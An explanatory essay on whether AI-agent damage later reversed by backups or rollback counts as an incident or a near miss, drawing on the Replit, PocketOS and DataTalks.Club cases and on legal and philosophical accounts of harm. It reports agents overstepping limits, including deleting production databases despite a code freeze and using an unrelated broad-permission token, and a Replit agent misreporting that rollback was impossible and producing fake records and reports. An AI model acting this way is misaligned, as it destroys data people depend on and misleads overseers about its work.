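# Whether AI agent damage undone by backups or rollback counts as an incident or a near miss

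## What happens when an agent's destructive action is undone

AI agents are AI systems that carry out actions through tools, such as running commands or calling a cloud provider's interface. They sometimes do damage that people later undo. An agent may delete a database, send money to the wrong account or change a setting that takes a service offline. Hours later, an engineer restores the data, the bank returns the money or somebody changes the setting back. Anyone who keeps a record of AI failures then has to decide what kind of event this was and how severe it was.

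The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) provides the usual definitions. An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD classes a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, as a hazard. A database that an agent deletes and someone restores the same day doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The reasons lie in how the deletion happens and what it means for the database to be restored.

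### How an agent reaches a live system

An agent can run a destructive command itself, whereas a chatbot can only suggest one for somebody else to run. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper on changing an agent's instructions while it works, uses "agent" only for systems that execute multi-step plans with observable side effects. These side effects include writing files, sending messages and calling APIs, the interfaces through which one program instructs another.

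The agent needs credentials for most of this. A developer gives it a token, a string of characters that a cloud provider accepts as proof of authority, and the agent can then do whatever the token permits. That depends on how the provider designed its tokens and how carefully the developer chose one.

Software teams usually keep at least two environments. Production is the system that customers use, and it holds the real data. Engineers try out changes in a test or staging environment, where a deletion does little harm. This separation protects production only if credentials are restricted to one environment. Jacobs described a case where they weren't in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential mismatch and tried to clear it by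 deleting a storage volume. It assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. The volume held production data, and the token's broad permissions let the agent delete it in nine seconds with one API call.

### From the command to the leftovers

A deletion at Google in 2012 shows the stages of such an event unusually well, though it involved no AI. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, gives the dates.

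On 6 February engineers at Google Music first ran a rewritten program for erasing tracks that users had deleted. It immediately removed references to those tracks, but also to tracks that nobody had deleted. The engineers noticed nothing wrong, so they let a further stage erase the audio itself. On 6 March a user complained that some songs were being skipped, and the next day an engineer traced the fault to the deletion program. By 8 March the team had switched the program off and counted about 600,000 affected tracks belonging to 21,000 users.

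Recovery started that afternoon. The backups were on tapes stored offsite, and the team had to recall 5,337 of them by truck. A vendor left 1,862 tapes behind on the first trip, and 17 turned out to be bad. On 13 March, 436,223 tracks became playable again. The program had erased about 161,000 others before anyone had backed them up. Most of these were store purchases or promotional tracks, which Google restored from the store's own copies. Users had uploaded the rest, so Google had the software on their devices send the files again. This took more than a week and could only work if the user still had the file.

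The harm could be dated to 6 February, when the data was lost, although no one felt any effect then, or to the first time a listener tried to play a song and couldn't. In a busy production system, these two moments are close together. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, for example, reports that some of PocketOS's customers could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

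The end of the incident is no easier to date. Service returned on 13 March, but the last uploads came later, and recovery could not undo the weeks in which users' songs had been skipped. According to Google, users can seldom tell a long outage from data loss. Its chapter describes an email provider that went down for a week, announced that all its users' mail was permanently lost, and several days later found that it could recover the mail. The provider had technically lost no data, but some users had already set up new addresses and left.

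An agent that has caused damage can be unreliable when asked to help repair it, which complicates recovery because asking the agent is the obvious first step. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes two cases from July 2025. An agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a production database and told its user that a rollback was impossible, but the user tried one anyway and it worked. In the other case, Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, failed to create a folder, carried on as if the folder existed, and destroyed a user's files one by one by "moving" them into it. When asked to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the nonexistent folder. Vanlightly concludes that the fault that causes the damage may also spoil the repair, so recovery should rely on something outside the agent. Two anecdotes from users' posts are thin evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism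 seems plausible.

### The means of undoing

A backup is a separate copy of data kept for restoring it after a loss. Google distinguishes backups from archives, which may hold the same information but can't be loaded back into the running application. A snapshot is a read-only record of a data store at one moment. It is quick to restore, but it often sits on the same storage as the original and can be lost along with it. PocketOS lost its newer backups this way because they were on the same volume as its live data, and one call deleted both.

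A replica serves a different purpose from a backup. It is a live copy of the data that receives every change as it happens, so it can take over if a disk fails or a data centre burns down. The replication software copies deletions to every replica just as it copies other changes, probably before anyone has noticed the mistake, so the deleted table ends up empty in every copy.

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state, which discards whatever changed since. Replit documents two separate procedures. Rolling back to a checkpoint returns the project's files, its development database and the agent's memory to an earlier state, but does not change the production database. For production, point-in-time recovery lets the user restore the database to any second within a set window, which is seven days by default. The restored data replaces the live data. The user can then go back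 further but not forward again, so a mistyped timestamp can cause further damage.

Soft delete hides data for a set period before erasing it. Google gives 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common choices. A cloud provider can also do this without the customer seeing it. The data disappears from the customer's application immediately, but the provider keeps it for up to a few weeks. A customer may therefore sincerely report that everything is lost when it is not. Restoring the data can also be slow. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* gives a rate of roughly 10 million objects an hour, so restoring a billion objects takes about four days.

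Each of these methods can restore the old state and still leave harm that a comparison with the old state would miss. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint that sorts agents' actions by how far they can be reversed, sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the prior state in full, whoever is restoring it already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

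Waghmare and Sufi then tried some simple repairs on small artificial examples. When a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but stopped without changing the file when they were on the same line. In a test database, deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to exactly its former state, but also destroyed a row that someone had added since. Checking that a system matches its earlier state therefore doesn't establish that nothing was lost. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often real recoveries go this way.

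### Recovery point and recovery time

Engineers describe a recovery by its recovery point and its recovery time. The recovery point is the moment of the last usable copy. Anything users wrote after that point is lost unless someone rebuilds it. The recovery time runs from the damage until the service works again.

Suppose an online shop copies its database every night at 02:00. At 15:00 an agent deletes the database. Staff load the 02:00 copy, and the shop reopens at 19:00. The recovery point is 02:00, so thirteen hours of orders are missing. The recovery time is four hours, during which the shop could take no orders. Data loss and downtime can vary separately. If the shop had kept a continuous history of changes, it might have lost only seconds of orders but could still have been closed for four hours.

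At 19:00 the shop is open again, but its records are incomplete. A customer who paid at 11:00 has a receipt for an order the shop has no record of. Somebody has to reconstruct the day's orders from card payments and confirmation emails, much as PocketOS's founder did with his customers' bookings. The residual loss is what remains lost or spent after recovery: downtime, labour, missing data and effects on third parties.

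The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, uses similar terms for targets. Its recovery time objective is the longest a system may stay unavailable before the effects on other systems and on the organisation's work become unacceptable. Its recovery point objective is the point before the disruption to which the organisation can recover its data, and it reflects how much data loss the organisation's work can tolerate. NIST also tells planners to include the time needed to reprocess data when they judge whether an outage is tolerable. Including it would put the real end of the shop's outage well after 19:00. These objectives are only plans, and actual recovery may take much longer, such as four days when the firm planned for four hours.

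### Payments and settings

Restoring a nightly backup does not recover money that an agent has paid out. Zhai and colleagues distinguish reversible actions, which have an exact inverse, from compensable ones, where a further step reaches an acceptable state at some cost, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee. They class a settled payment as irreversible. The payer can still hope that the recipient will return the money in a second payment.

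Suppose an agent pays a supplier twice on Monday and the supplier returns the surplus on Thursday. The refund restores the balance, but the firm went without the money for three days. If its account ran out of money on Tuesday, the refund will not cancel the overdraft charge or make a bounced wage payment arrive on time. Waghmare and Sufi make the general point that the existence of a refund does not show that all the consequences have a limit. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that few systems can roll back an agent's own stored state and even fewer can undo outside effects such as payments and deletions. Banks, cloud providers and staff do most of the undoing.

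An engineer can usually restore a changed configuration setting exactly, but this may not undo the effects of the change. Suppose an agent makes a private storage folder public at noon and an engineer makes it private again at one o'clock. Anyone who downloaded the files during that hour still has them, and restoring a backup would not change that. If the agent had instead locked customers out for the hour, changing the setting back would restore their access but would not serve the requests that the system had refused.

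### Four outcomes

An agent's attempt at a destructive action can therefore end in four ways.

1. Blocked before effect. A permission check or a person stops the command, and nothing changes on the live system.
2. Executed and fully restored. The command takes effect, and someone later brings back all of the data, the money or the setting. On Vanlightly's account the Replit deletion ended like this.
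3. Executed and partly restored. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian trade-press report, describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that mistook a production database for a test one; the backups saved only part of the data.
4. Executed and lost. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* is about a finished season which, if the report is right, cannot now air.

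"Fully restored" describes the data, the money or the setting. It leaves open what happened to people while the thing was missing.

Most people would call the blocked command a near miss and the lost season an incident. Cases where data is restored are harder to classify. A fully restored database may look like a near miss to someone who checks it afterward, but like an incident to someone who needed it before it was restored. When only some of the data is recovered, it is easier to say that harm occurred, but one still has to decide whether to grade the event by everything the agent deleted or only by what was permanently lost.

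## Documented cases and what recovery left behind

In the three best-documented cases of an AI agent destroying live data, the owner got the data back. The cases happened in July 2025 on the coding platform Replit, in February 2026 at the data engineering course site DataTalks.Club, and in April 2026 at PocketOS. The accounts come from the people who lost the data, the companies that hosted it, and reporters who worked largely from both sides' posts. These accounts disagree about how long recovery took and sometimes about who carried it out.

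### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses. In July 2025 he tried building an application on Replit, where an AI agent writes and runs code from a user's description. He liked it at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that after three and a half days he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan and said he wasn't even mad about it.

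On the ninth day, Lemkin found that Replit's agent had erased the live database. He had told it to observe a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software or the systems it runs on. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes one of his instructions, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." The freeze consisted only of written instructions like this one. When Lemkin ordered another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds, and he concluded that Replit had no way to enforce one.

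The usual figures for the loss, 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, come from the agent's reply when Lemkin questioned it. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) gives rounded versions of these figures, and nobody seems to have published a separate count. Other parts of the agent's replies were unreliable. It wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building the application for nine days (the contact records may have been older). It also wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing empty query results. Models generate such explanations on request, so this one is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. When Lemkin asked for a severity score, the agent rated the deletion 95 out of 100, presumably because it assumed the data was permanently lost.

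According to Lemkin's account of 19 July, Replit's agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible, and also said that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database. SFist reported that Replit later attributed the claim to "hallucination", the usual word for a model confidently making things up. Lemkin could have found the right answer in Replit's quick-start guide. The Stack quotes the passage, which lists database changes among the things that a rollback reverses.

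Reports differ on who restored the data. Nolan writes that Lemkin recovered it manually. SFist reports that Replit confirmed the database was restored from a backup. Fast Company's interview with Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, credits Replit with the recovery in its opening, which is reproduced in the Spanish university blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. These accounts are compatible if Lemkin started the rollback and Replit's stored checkpoint supplied the data, which is the most likely reading of Lemkin's own post.

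The rollback probably worked because the development environment could still reach live data, which also made the deletion possible. The guide described rollback as a feature of the development environment. Masad wrote on 20 July that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and that Replit had begun separating development and production databases automatically. Replit's current recovery procedures keep the two apart.

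None of these accounts gives the downtime, but Lemkin complained publicly about the deletion on 18 July and posted about the successful rollback on 19 July, so the records were probably missing for about a day. It is also unclear how old the checkpoint was, and therefore how much recent work the rollback discarded. The accounts mention nobody besides Lemkin who needed the records while they were missing. The Stack doubted that "production" was the right word for what it called a "pet project". If that is fair, the harm fell almost entirely on Lemkin, who lost working time and spent some hours believing that his data was gone.

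Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and, according to NDTV, promised a postmortem and a refund "for the trouble". The refund was compensation to a customer and did not reverse any payment made by the agent. Masad also announced a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. Lemkin welcomed the changes and kept using the product for a while. He told Nolan that if he had known more about AI, the same things would have happened, except that he would have challenged the agent's statement about the database and discovered it was wrong.

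Many retellings conflate the deletion with another of Lemkin's complaints, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 records of fictional people. SFist, for example, describes invented data as part of an attempt to cover up the deletion. In The Register's chronology, Lemkin complained about fake data and fake reports, which he said the agent used to hide bugs, before he found the database gone. He mentioned the 4,000 records separately, in a video he posted later. They were not part of the data that the agent deleted and the rollback restored. Creating them would be a different kind of failure, and a backup can preserve fake records along with real ones.

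### PocketOS, April 2026

Reports of how long the repair took at PocketOS range from thirty minutes to two days, but dating each event resolves most of the disagreement.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published on Saturday 25 April, and said it had happened the previous afternoon. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. After encountering a credential mismatch, it searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

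The volume's own backups were gone too, and the newest copy Crane could still reach was three months old. At first, he had therefore lost three months of reservations and every customer account created in that time. He loaded the old copy, and by the time he wrote his post, his customers were, in his words, "operational, with significant data gaps".

Crane also wrote that more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion and that Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports this as "a 30-hour outage", and so does the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Crane's post doesn't support that, because the service was already running on old data when he wrote it and he never said how long it had been completely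 down. About 30 hours of disruption fairly describes the period up to his post, but the disruption had not ended by then.

On Sunday 26 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a post of his dated 27 April, perhaps because of a time zone difference. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* says it took less than an hour, and Computing says two days. These figures can all be right, because Computing counted from the deletion and the others from when Cooper took charge. Leib does understate the time between the deletion and the announcement by calling Sunday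 the day after the incident, because the agent deleted the data on Friday.

It is less clear when Cooper first learned of the deletion. Crane told ABC News that Cooper had acted "the moment he found out". But in his Saturday post, Crane said he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted Cooper's startled reply. Later in the post, he complained that Cooper had not responded publicly. Perhaps Cooper saw a brief message on Friday and understood only on Sunday that a business had lost its records. Either way, the technical work took very little of the two days. PocketOS spent most of that time waiting for someone who knew of a usable copy and could restore it.

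Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" of its customers' data, whether or not customers have set up their own backups. Abdelwahab adds that the agent's call made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in the control panel, which suggests that some data survived where the customer couldn't see it. Crane had concluded from Railway's documentation that the volume's backups were gone. Cooper's statement to ABC mentions both kinds of backup, so it is unclear which supplied the data.

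Crane could not have counted on this outcome. In a Railway support forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that a deletion through this API call was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made from the dashboard. It is unclear from the thread whether an agent made the call. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the recovery window to API deletions.

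According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS got "all their data" back, while Tom's Hardware more cautiously says "apparently in full". Crane confirmed the recovery but does not seem to have published a comparison of the records before and after. From Saturday at the latest, PocketOS's customers were working on the three-month-old copy, presumably entering new bookings. Somebody then had to combine those entries with the recovered database, and none of the accounts explains how that went.

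Crane also expected to spend weeks reconciling his accounts with the payment company Stripe, which was still billing customers whose records had vanished from his database. He wrote this before Railway recovered the records, so the recovery probably removed much of the problem. But Crane had already spent that Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings, and neither he nor the firms could get that time back. The firms had no part in the decision to use an agent.

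### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, blamed himself. The postmortem he published as alexeyondata, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, has the most precise timeline of any of these cases.

Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file. On the evening of 26 February he started work on a new laptop and forgot that the state file was still on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build a second set. Grigorev stopped it and asked his agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to remove only the duplicates.

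Grigorev then fetched an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev did not notice. Terraform's list now described the real course platform. The agent had been deleting duplicates one at a time, but now suggested running `terraform destroy`, which removes everything on the list. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. At about 11 p.m. the command removed the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers that spread traffic among them.

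In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said he had explicitly told the agent to leave production alone but was running it in a mode that skipped permission checks. He also said the agent had earlier advised him to keep the new project separate from the old one, and he had overruled it to save a few dollars a month.

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev was not worried at first, because AWS, Amazon's cloud division, made a snapshot every night at 2 a.m. He then found that deleting the database had also deleted its automated snapshots. The console still listed the creation of the latest snapshot, but he couldn't open it.

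Around midnight he paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Support staff replied within about 40 minutes and found a snapshot he could not see. They could not restore it immediately and passed the case to an internal team. Meanwhile, he quickly rebuilt the other infrastructure and simplified it a little. At about 10 p.m. on Friday the snapshot reappeared in his account, and he loaded it into a new database. Going by the times he reports, the platform was down for about 23 hours, which he rounds to 24.

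To check the result, he counted the rows in the course answers table, the largest he mentions, and found 1,943,200. He wrote that all the homework was visible and told Rootly that everything was back to normal. He doesn't give a row count from before the deletion, so the total doesn't rule out the loss of a day's work. If AWS restored the 2 a.m. snapshot, anything students submitted in the following 21 hours would be missing unless somebody entered it again. He reports no such gap, and AWS may have restored a later snapshot.

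The known harms that recovery did not undo are a day offline during a course, Grigorev's labour, and the higher support fee, which he was still paying when he wrote the postmortem. Fortune (2026) also reports that AWS support helped him restore the data. The summary in the OECD's monitor, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, states that he "lost 2.5 years of data" and does not mention that he got it back. He had reason to fear that loss for about an hour and a half. He had begun to think about how to reconstruct the current course, but he wrote that the loss would have been permanent for older courses.

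### An infrastructure change at AWS

Citing people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times first reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system in December 2025, and that the agent had chosen to delete the environment and recreate it. Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to track their spending, was then interrupted for about 13 hours in one region in mainland China, though nobody reported lost data.

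Amazon disputed the story in a public reply. It accepted that an interruption had occurred but blamed user error. An engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have had, and Amazon argued that the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said that its computing, storage and database services had kept running and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. Afterwards it made peer review mandatory for production access.

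The two versions conflict mainly over the cause. Both describe a service going down and coming back, so Amazon's rebuttal bears more on whether to count this as an AI failure than on whether harm occurred. Even if the permissions were wrong, the agent's choice may still have mattered, since a person with the same permissions might not have deleted a working environment. Public accounts give few details about how the engineers restored the service. The interruption may have lasted more than half as long as the one at DataTalks.Club, but it seems to have affected far fewer people than its length would suggest, because customers can usually wait a day to look at a spending report.

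### Where recovery fell short

Other agents' deletions ended less well, though the evidence for them is thinner. In late 2025 a user of Google Antigravity, a coding environment built around agents, reported on Reddit that the agent had wiped an entire drive. He had asked it to clear a project's cache, a folder of temporary files, but it ran the deletion at the top level of the drive. The command bypassed the recycle bin, from which he could otherwise have restored the files. He said recovery software failed to bring back his images and videos.

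Like the agent at PocketOS, the Claude Opus 5 agent in the July 2026 case that Antipov described mistook live data for test data. The outcomes differed because Railway had another copy of the PocketOS data, while the backups in Antipov's case were incomplete. A record based only on the agents' behaviour would group the two cases together.

The television edit that Tom's Hardware reported lost in October 2026 is the most severe of these cases, if the report is accurate. It is also the hardest to check, because it rests on a claim of total loss, and someone may still find a copy. Such claims have proved wrong before, after Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev each had good reason to think at some point that their data was gone.

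There seems to be no well-documented public case of an agent making a payment that the recipient later refunded, perhaps only because businesses settle such mistakes privately. A duplicate payment to a supplier is an ordinary bookkeeping problem, and a firm has little reason to announce that an agent caused it. For now, any analysis of refunded payments has to rely on banks' experience and invented examples.

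| Case | What the agent did | First loss | What brought it back | Time to recovery | What stayed lost or spent | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database during a code freeze | Records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, by the agent's count | Rollback to a checkpoint | Not published; probably about a day | Lemkin's time; any changes since the checkpoint | Lemkin and Replit, through The Register, Nolan and SFist |
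| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Ran `terraform destroy` on production | 2.5 years of course data, the servers and the visible snapshots | A snapshot that AWS had kept out of the customer's sight | About 23 to 24 hours | A day offline; labour; about 10% on the cloud bill | Grigorev, in alexeyondata and Rootly |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a storage volume with one API call | All live data; the newest copy within reach was three months old | The old copy, then Railway's own backups | About two days, of which 30 minutes went on the final restoration | A weekend of manual work by PocketOS and its customers | Crane, Abdelwahab and Leib |
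| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Deleted and recreated an environment, according to the press | A cost-tracking service in one region | Not described in detail | About 13 hours | The interruption | Financial Times; Amazon disputes the cause |
| Google Antigravity, late 2025 | Deleted the contents of a drive | The user's files | Recovery software, with poor results | No full recovery | Images and videos, except any he had copied elsewhere | The user |
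| Claude Opus 5 mix-up, July 2026 | Mistook production for a test database | A production database | Backups, in part | No full recovery | The data that the backups did not cover | Antipov |
| Television edit, October 2026 | Deleted a show's entire edit | A finished season | Nothing so far | None | The season, if the report is right | Tom's Hardware |

### How far the cases generalise

These cases became known because somebody chose to publish them or talk to a reporter. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, by Leib's count, while the customer whose volume disappeared eleven days earlier got a short answer on a support forum. An engineer who reverses an agent's mistake in ten minutes will rarely write about it, and a company that loses data for good may prefer to keep quiet, so the public cases can't be used to estimate what share of destructive actions end in full recovery.

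Most of the people and companies giving these accounts also had something at stake. Crane was blaming two suppliers and had contacted lawyers. Railway's explanation appeared in a post that promoted its safety features. Replit and Amazon were defending their products. Grigorev's account of who was at fault is easier to trust because he accepted the blame himself, but AWS has not published its side. No outsider has compared the restored data with the original in any of the three full recoveries, so "fully restored" means that the owner or the host was satisfied.

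Most of the victims were also individuals or very small firms that kept their data with a hosting company and had few colleagues to check what an agent was doing. A bank or a hospital has more controls between an agent and its live systems, and many more people would suffer if those controls failed. The recovery times and costs in these cases are therefore not a reliable guide to what a bank or a hospital would face.

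Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) avoids the problem of self-selected stories by sampling nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's public API. A tool call is a single request by a model to run a command, read a file or use an outside service. Claude classified the calls, and about 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of emailing a customer.

That is one call in 125, or about 8,000 in a sample of a million. The share is low partly because the total includes many harmless steps, such as reading files. An agent may make hundreds of calls in one long task, so the share of tasks that contain an irreversible action could be much higher, depending on how such actions cluster. The figure also doesn't measure harm. Most emails to customers do no damage, even though they can't be unsent, and a reversible action may still close a business for a day.

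It is also hard to tell from a single call whether anyone will be able to undo it. That depends on what copies exist, who can reach them and how soon anyone notices, and the request contains little of this information. Railway's documentation described the PocketOS agent's call as permanent, so a careful classifier would probably have put it among the irreversible 0.8%, but Crane had his data back two days later.

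## Whether a repaired loss is still a harm

People who call a restored database a near miss are usually relying on an argument like this:

1. An incident requires actual harm.
2. An event harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. Full restoration leaves nobody worse off.
4. So a deletion that someone fully reverses harms nobody, and at most it could have done harm. It is a near miss.

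The first premise comes from the OECD's definition of an incident. Some other bodies call any unplanned disruption an incident, and anyone who accepts their definition can reject the premise. Under the OECD's definition, the conclusion depends on what harm is and what restoration achieves.

### What people are worse off than

The second premise is a version of philosophers' counterfactual comparative account of harm. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) formulates this as the view that an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if that person fares better in the closest possible world without the event, meaning the one where the event doesn't happen and everything else stays as similar as it can. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg applied much the same test to interests in *Harm to Others* (1984), where an act sets back someone's interest if it leaves that interest worse off than it would otherwise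 have been. His version is convenient here because a firm has interests, even if it has no well-being.

On a historical account, by contrast, an event harms people when it leaves them worse off than they were before it.

The near-miss argument switches from one comparison to the other. When engineers call a database fully restored, they normally mean that it matches its earlier state, which is a historical comparison. The second premise requires a counterfactual one. If the online shop that lost its database at 15:00 and reopened at 19:00 recovered every order, its records at 19:00 would be exactly what they were at 15:00. The shop would be no worse off than before, but it would still be worse off than if the deletion had never happened, because its records would then have included four more hours of orders.

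### Overall and for a time

A defender of the argument might reply that four hours hardly matter in the long run. This raises the question of whether a person must be worse off overall to count as harmed, or only worse off for a time.

Suppose a student's course platform goes offline for a day, and we score each of her days by how well it goes for her. A normal day scores 10 and the day of the outage scores 6. Her days score 10 again once the platform returns, so her total for the week is 66 instead of 70. Restoring the platform stopped the loss from growing but did not make up the missing four points. She would need an unusually good day later, one she would not have had anyway, to make them up. It is debatable whether well-being adds up like this, but the scores show why a temporary loss is usually an overall loss too, if a small one.

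Sometimes a later gain offsets the loss. If everyone who couldn't order from the shop that afternoon returns the next morning, the owner is worse off on the evening of the outage but, at least in money, no worse off by the weekend. *What it means for an event to harm* distinguishes overall harm from "pro tanto" harm, which requires only that the person would have been better off in some respect without the event. The owner's anxiety that afternoon would count as pro tanto harm, even if she lost no money overall.

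The overall reading is awkward for anyone keeping records. Suppose the deletion frightens the owner into buying better backups, which save her business a year later. She may then be better off overall because the agent deleted her database. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) lists five objections that critics have raised, including a related one that the account makes it hard to see how we could harm people while benefiting them. It is easier to say that the deletion harmed her in one respect and helped her in another. A record-keeper can also identify that harm within days, without waiting to see how the rest of the owner's life turns out.

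### Problems with the counterfactual account

Many philosophers doubt the second premise. In his 2012 paper *Doing Away with Harm*, Ben Bradley considered the counterfactual account the most plausible one available but fatally flawed. His two main objections concern pre-emption and omission. Hanna tried to answer both, but a later paper titled *Harm* argues that he failed.

As an example of pre-emption, suppose an agent deletes a database one minute before the disk would have failed with the same consequences. Without the deletion, the owner would have had her data for only another minute, so the account implies that the agent did her almost no harm. Most people would still blame the outage on the deletion. As an example of omission, suppose a hosting company has a spare copy of a customer's data, owes the customer nothing, and doesn't mention the copy. The customer is worse off than if the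 company had spoken up, so the account counts the silence as a harm, although it looks more like a failure to help.

These difficulties do little to support calling restored data a near miss, because the main rival accounts make harm easier to find. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* discusses a causal account alongside the counterfactual one. On the causal account, an event harms people by causing them to be in a bad state. A traveller stranded at a rental desk because the booking has vanished may well be in a bad state for an hour, even if the booking is restored by evening. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh holds that a person can suffer harm either by being worse off or by being badly off. Matthew Hanser treats harm as an event, such as losing a basic good, and returning the good later would not mean that the loss never happened. However, a day's access to a spreadsheet probably isn't a basic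 good.

The third premise is weakest when applied to real recoveries. The owners got their data back, but PocketOS's customers had spent a weekend rebuilding bookings, and Lemkin had lost working time on Replit. Many quicker recoveries may leave no such losses.

### Washable paint and erased programs

Courts had to decide whether reversible changes count as damage long before anyone used AI agents. Their reasoning about the word "damage" is useful here, although criminal courts also ask whether a person deserves punishment, which has no bearing on how to classify an agent's mistake.

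In *Hardman v Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset*, a Crown Court case reported in 1986, anti-nuclear campaigners painted human silhouettes on a pavement. According to Case Judgments' *Hardman v Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset Constabulary*, a page for law students, the paint would have washed off in the rain within days, but the council paid workers to remove it first. The court held that the campaigners had caused damage. The Court of Appeal reviewed this and similar cases in *Attorney General's Reference on a Point of Law No. 1 of 2022* (2022), which arose from the toppling of a statue in Bristol, and noted that the paint had caused the council expense and inconvenience.

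The council could have avoided the expense by waiting for rain, and much of the work that follows a deletion could also be avoided by waiting. PocketOS's customers rebuilt bookings that Railway's copy would have supplied two days later, but they could not have known that, and they had people waiting for cars. Reasonable work done before anyone knows that the data will return still seems to be a harm caused by the deletion.

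The Court of Appeal took its general test from *Morphitis v Salmon*. Whether something is damage is a question of "fact and degree", and temporary impairment of a thing's value or usefulness can be enough. In *Morphitis* itself, a scratch on a scaffolding bar was not damage because scaffolding normally gets scratched. Digestible Notes' *Criminal damage cases*, another student guide, describes a defendant who spat on a police officer's raincoat. The spit wiped off easily, so there was no damage, but there would have been if the coat had needed dry cleaning.

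*Cox v Riley* applied similar reasoning to software. In 1984 an employee erased all 16 programs from the circuit card that controlled his firm's computerised saw. Without them the saw could do only limited manual work, which slowed production dramatically. He argued that the Criminal Damage Act 1971 protected only tangible property, which a program is not. The court replied that the charge concerned the card. Ormerod and Laird (2021), in *Computer misuse offences*, defend the decision because the card could not do its job for a time, even though someone could have reprogrammed it. They take the same view of *Whiteley*, in which a hacker had deleted and added files on a university network's disks. They write that it was irrelevant that the disks could be restored.

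The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, objected that stretching "damage" to cover data made the law uncertain. The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* therefore moved such cases to a new offence of unauthorised modification. Changing a computer's contents would no longer count as criminal damage unless it impaired the physical condition of the computer or storage medium. Under this rule, the employee in *Cox v Riley* would probably have escaped a conviction for criminal damage, but whether the programs could be replaced would not have mattered. The new offence could apply whether the modification, or its intended effect, was permanent or temporary.

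Parliament has since replaced that offence with a wider one, which also covers temporary impairment. Ormerod and Laird point out that the impairment need not occur if the offender intended it or was reckless about it. This weakens the Act as evidence about harm, since Parliament may punish conduct because it is dangerous, even if it causes no harm. *Cox v Riley* and *Whiteley* are better evidence because the prosecution had to prove actual damage.

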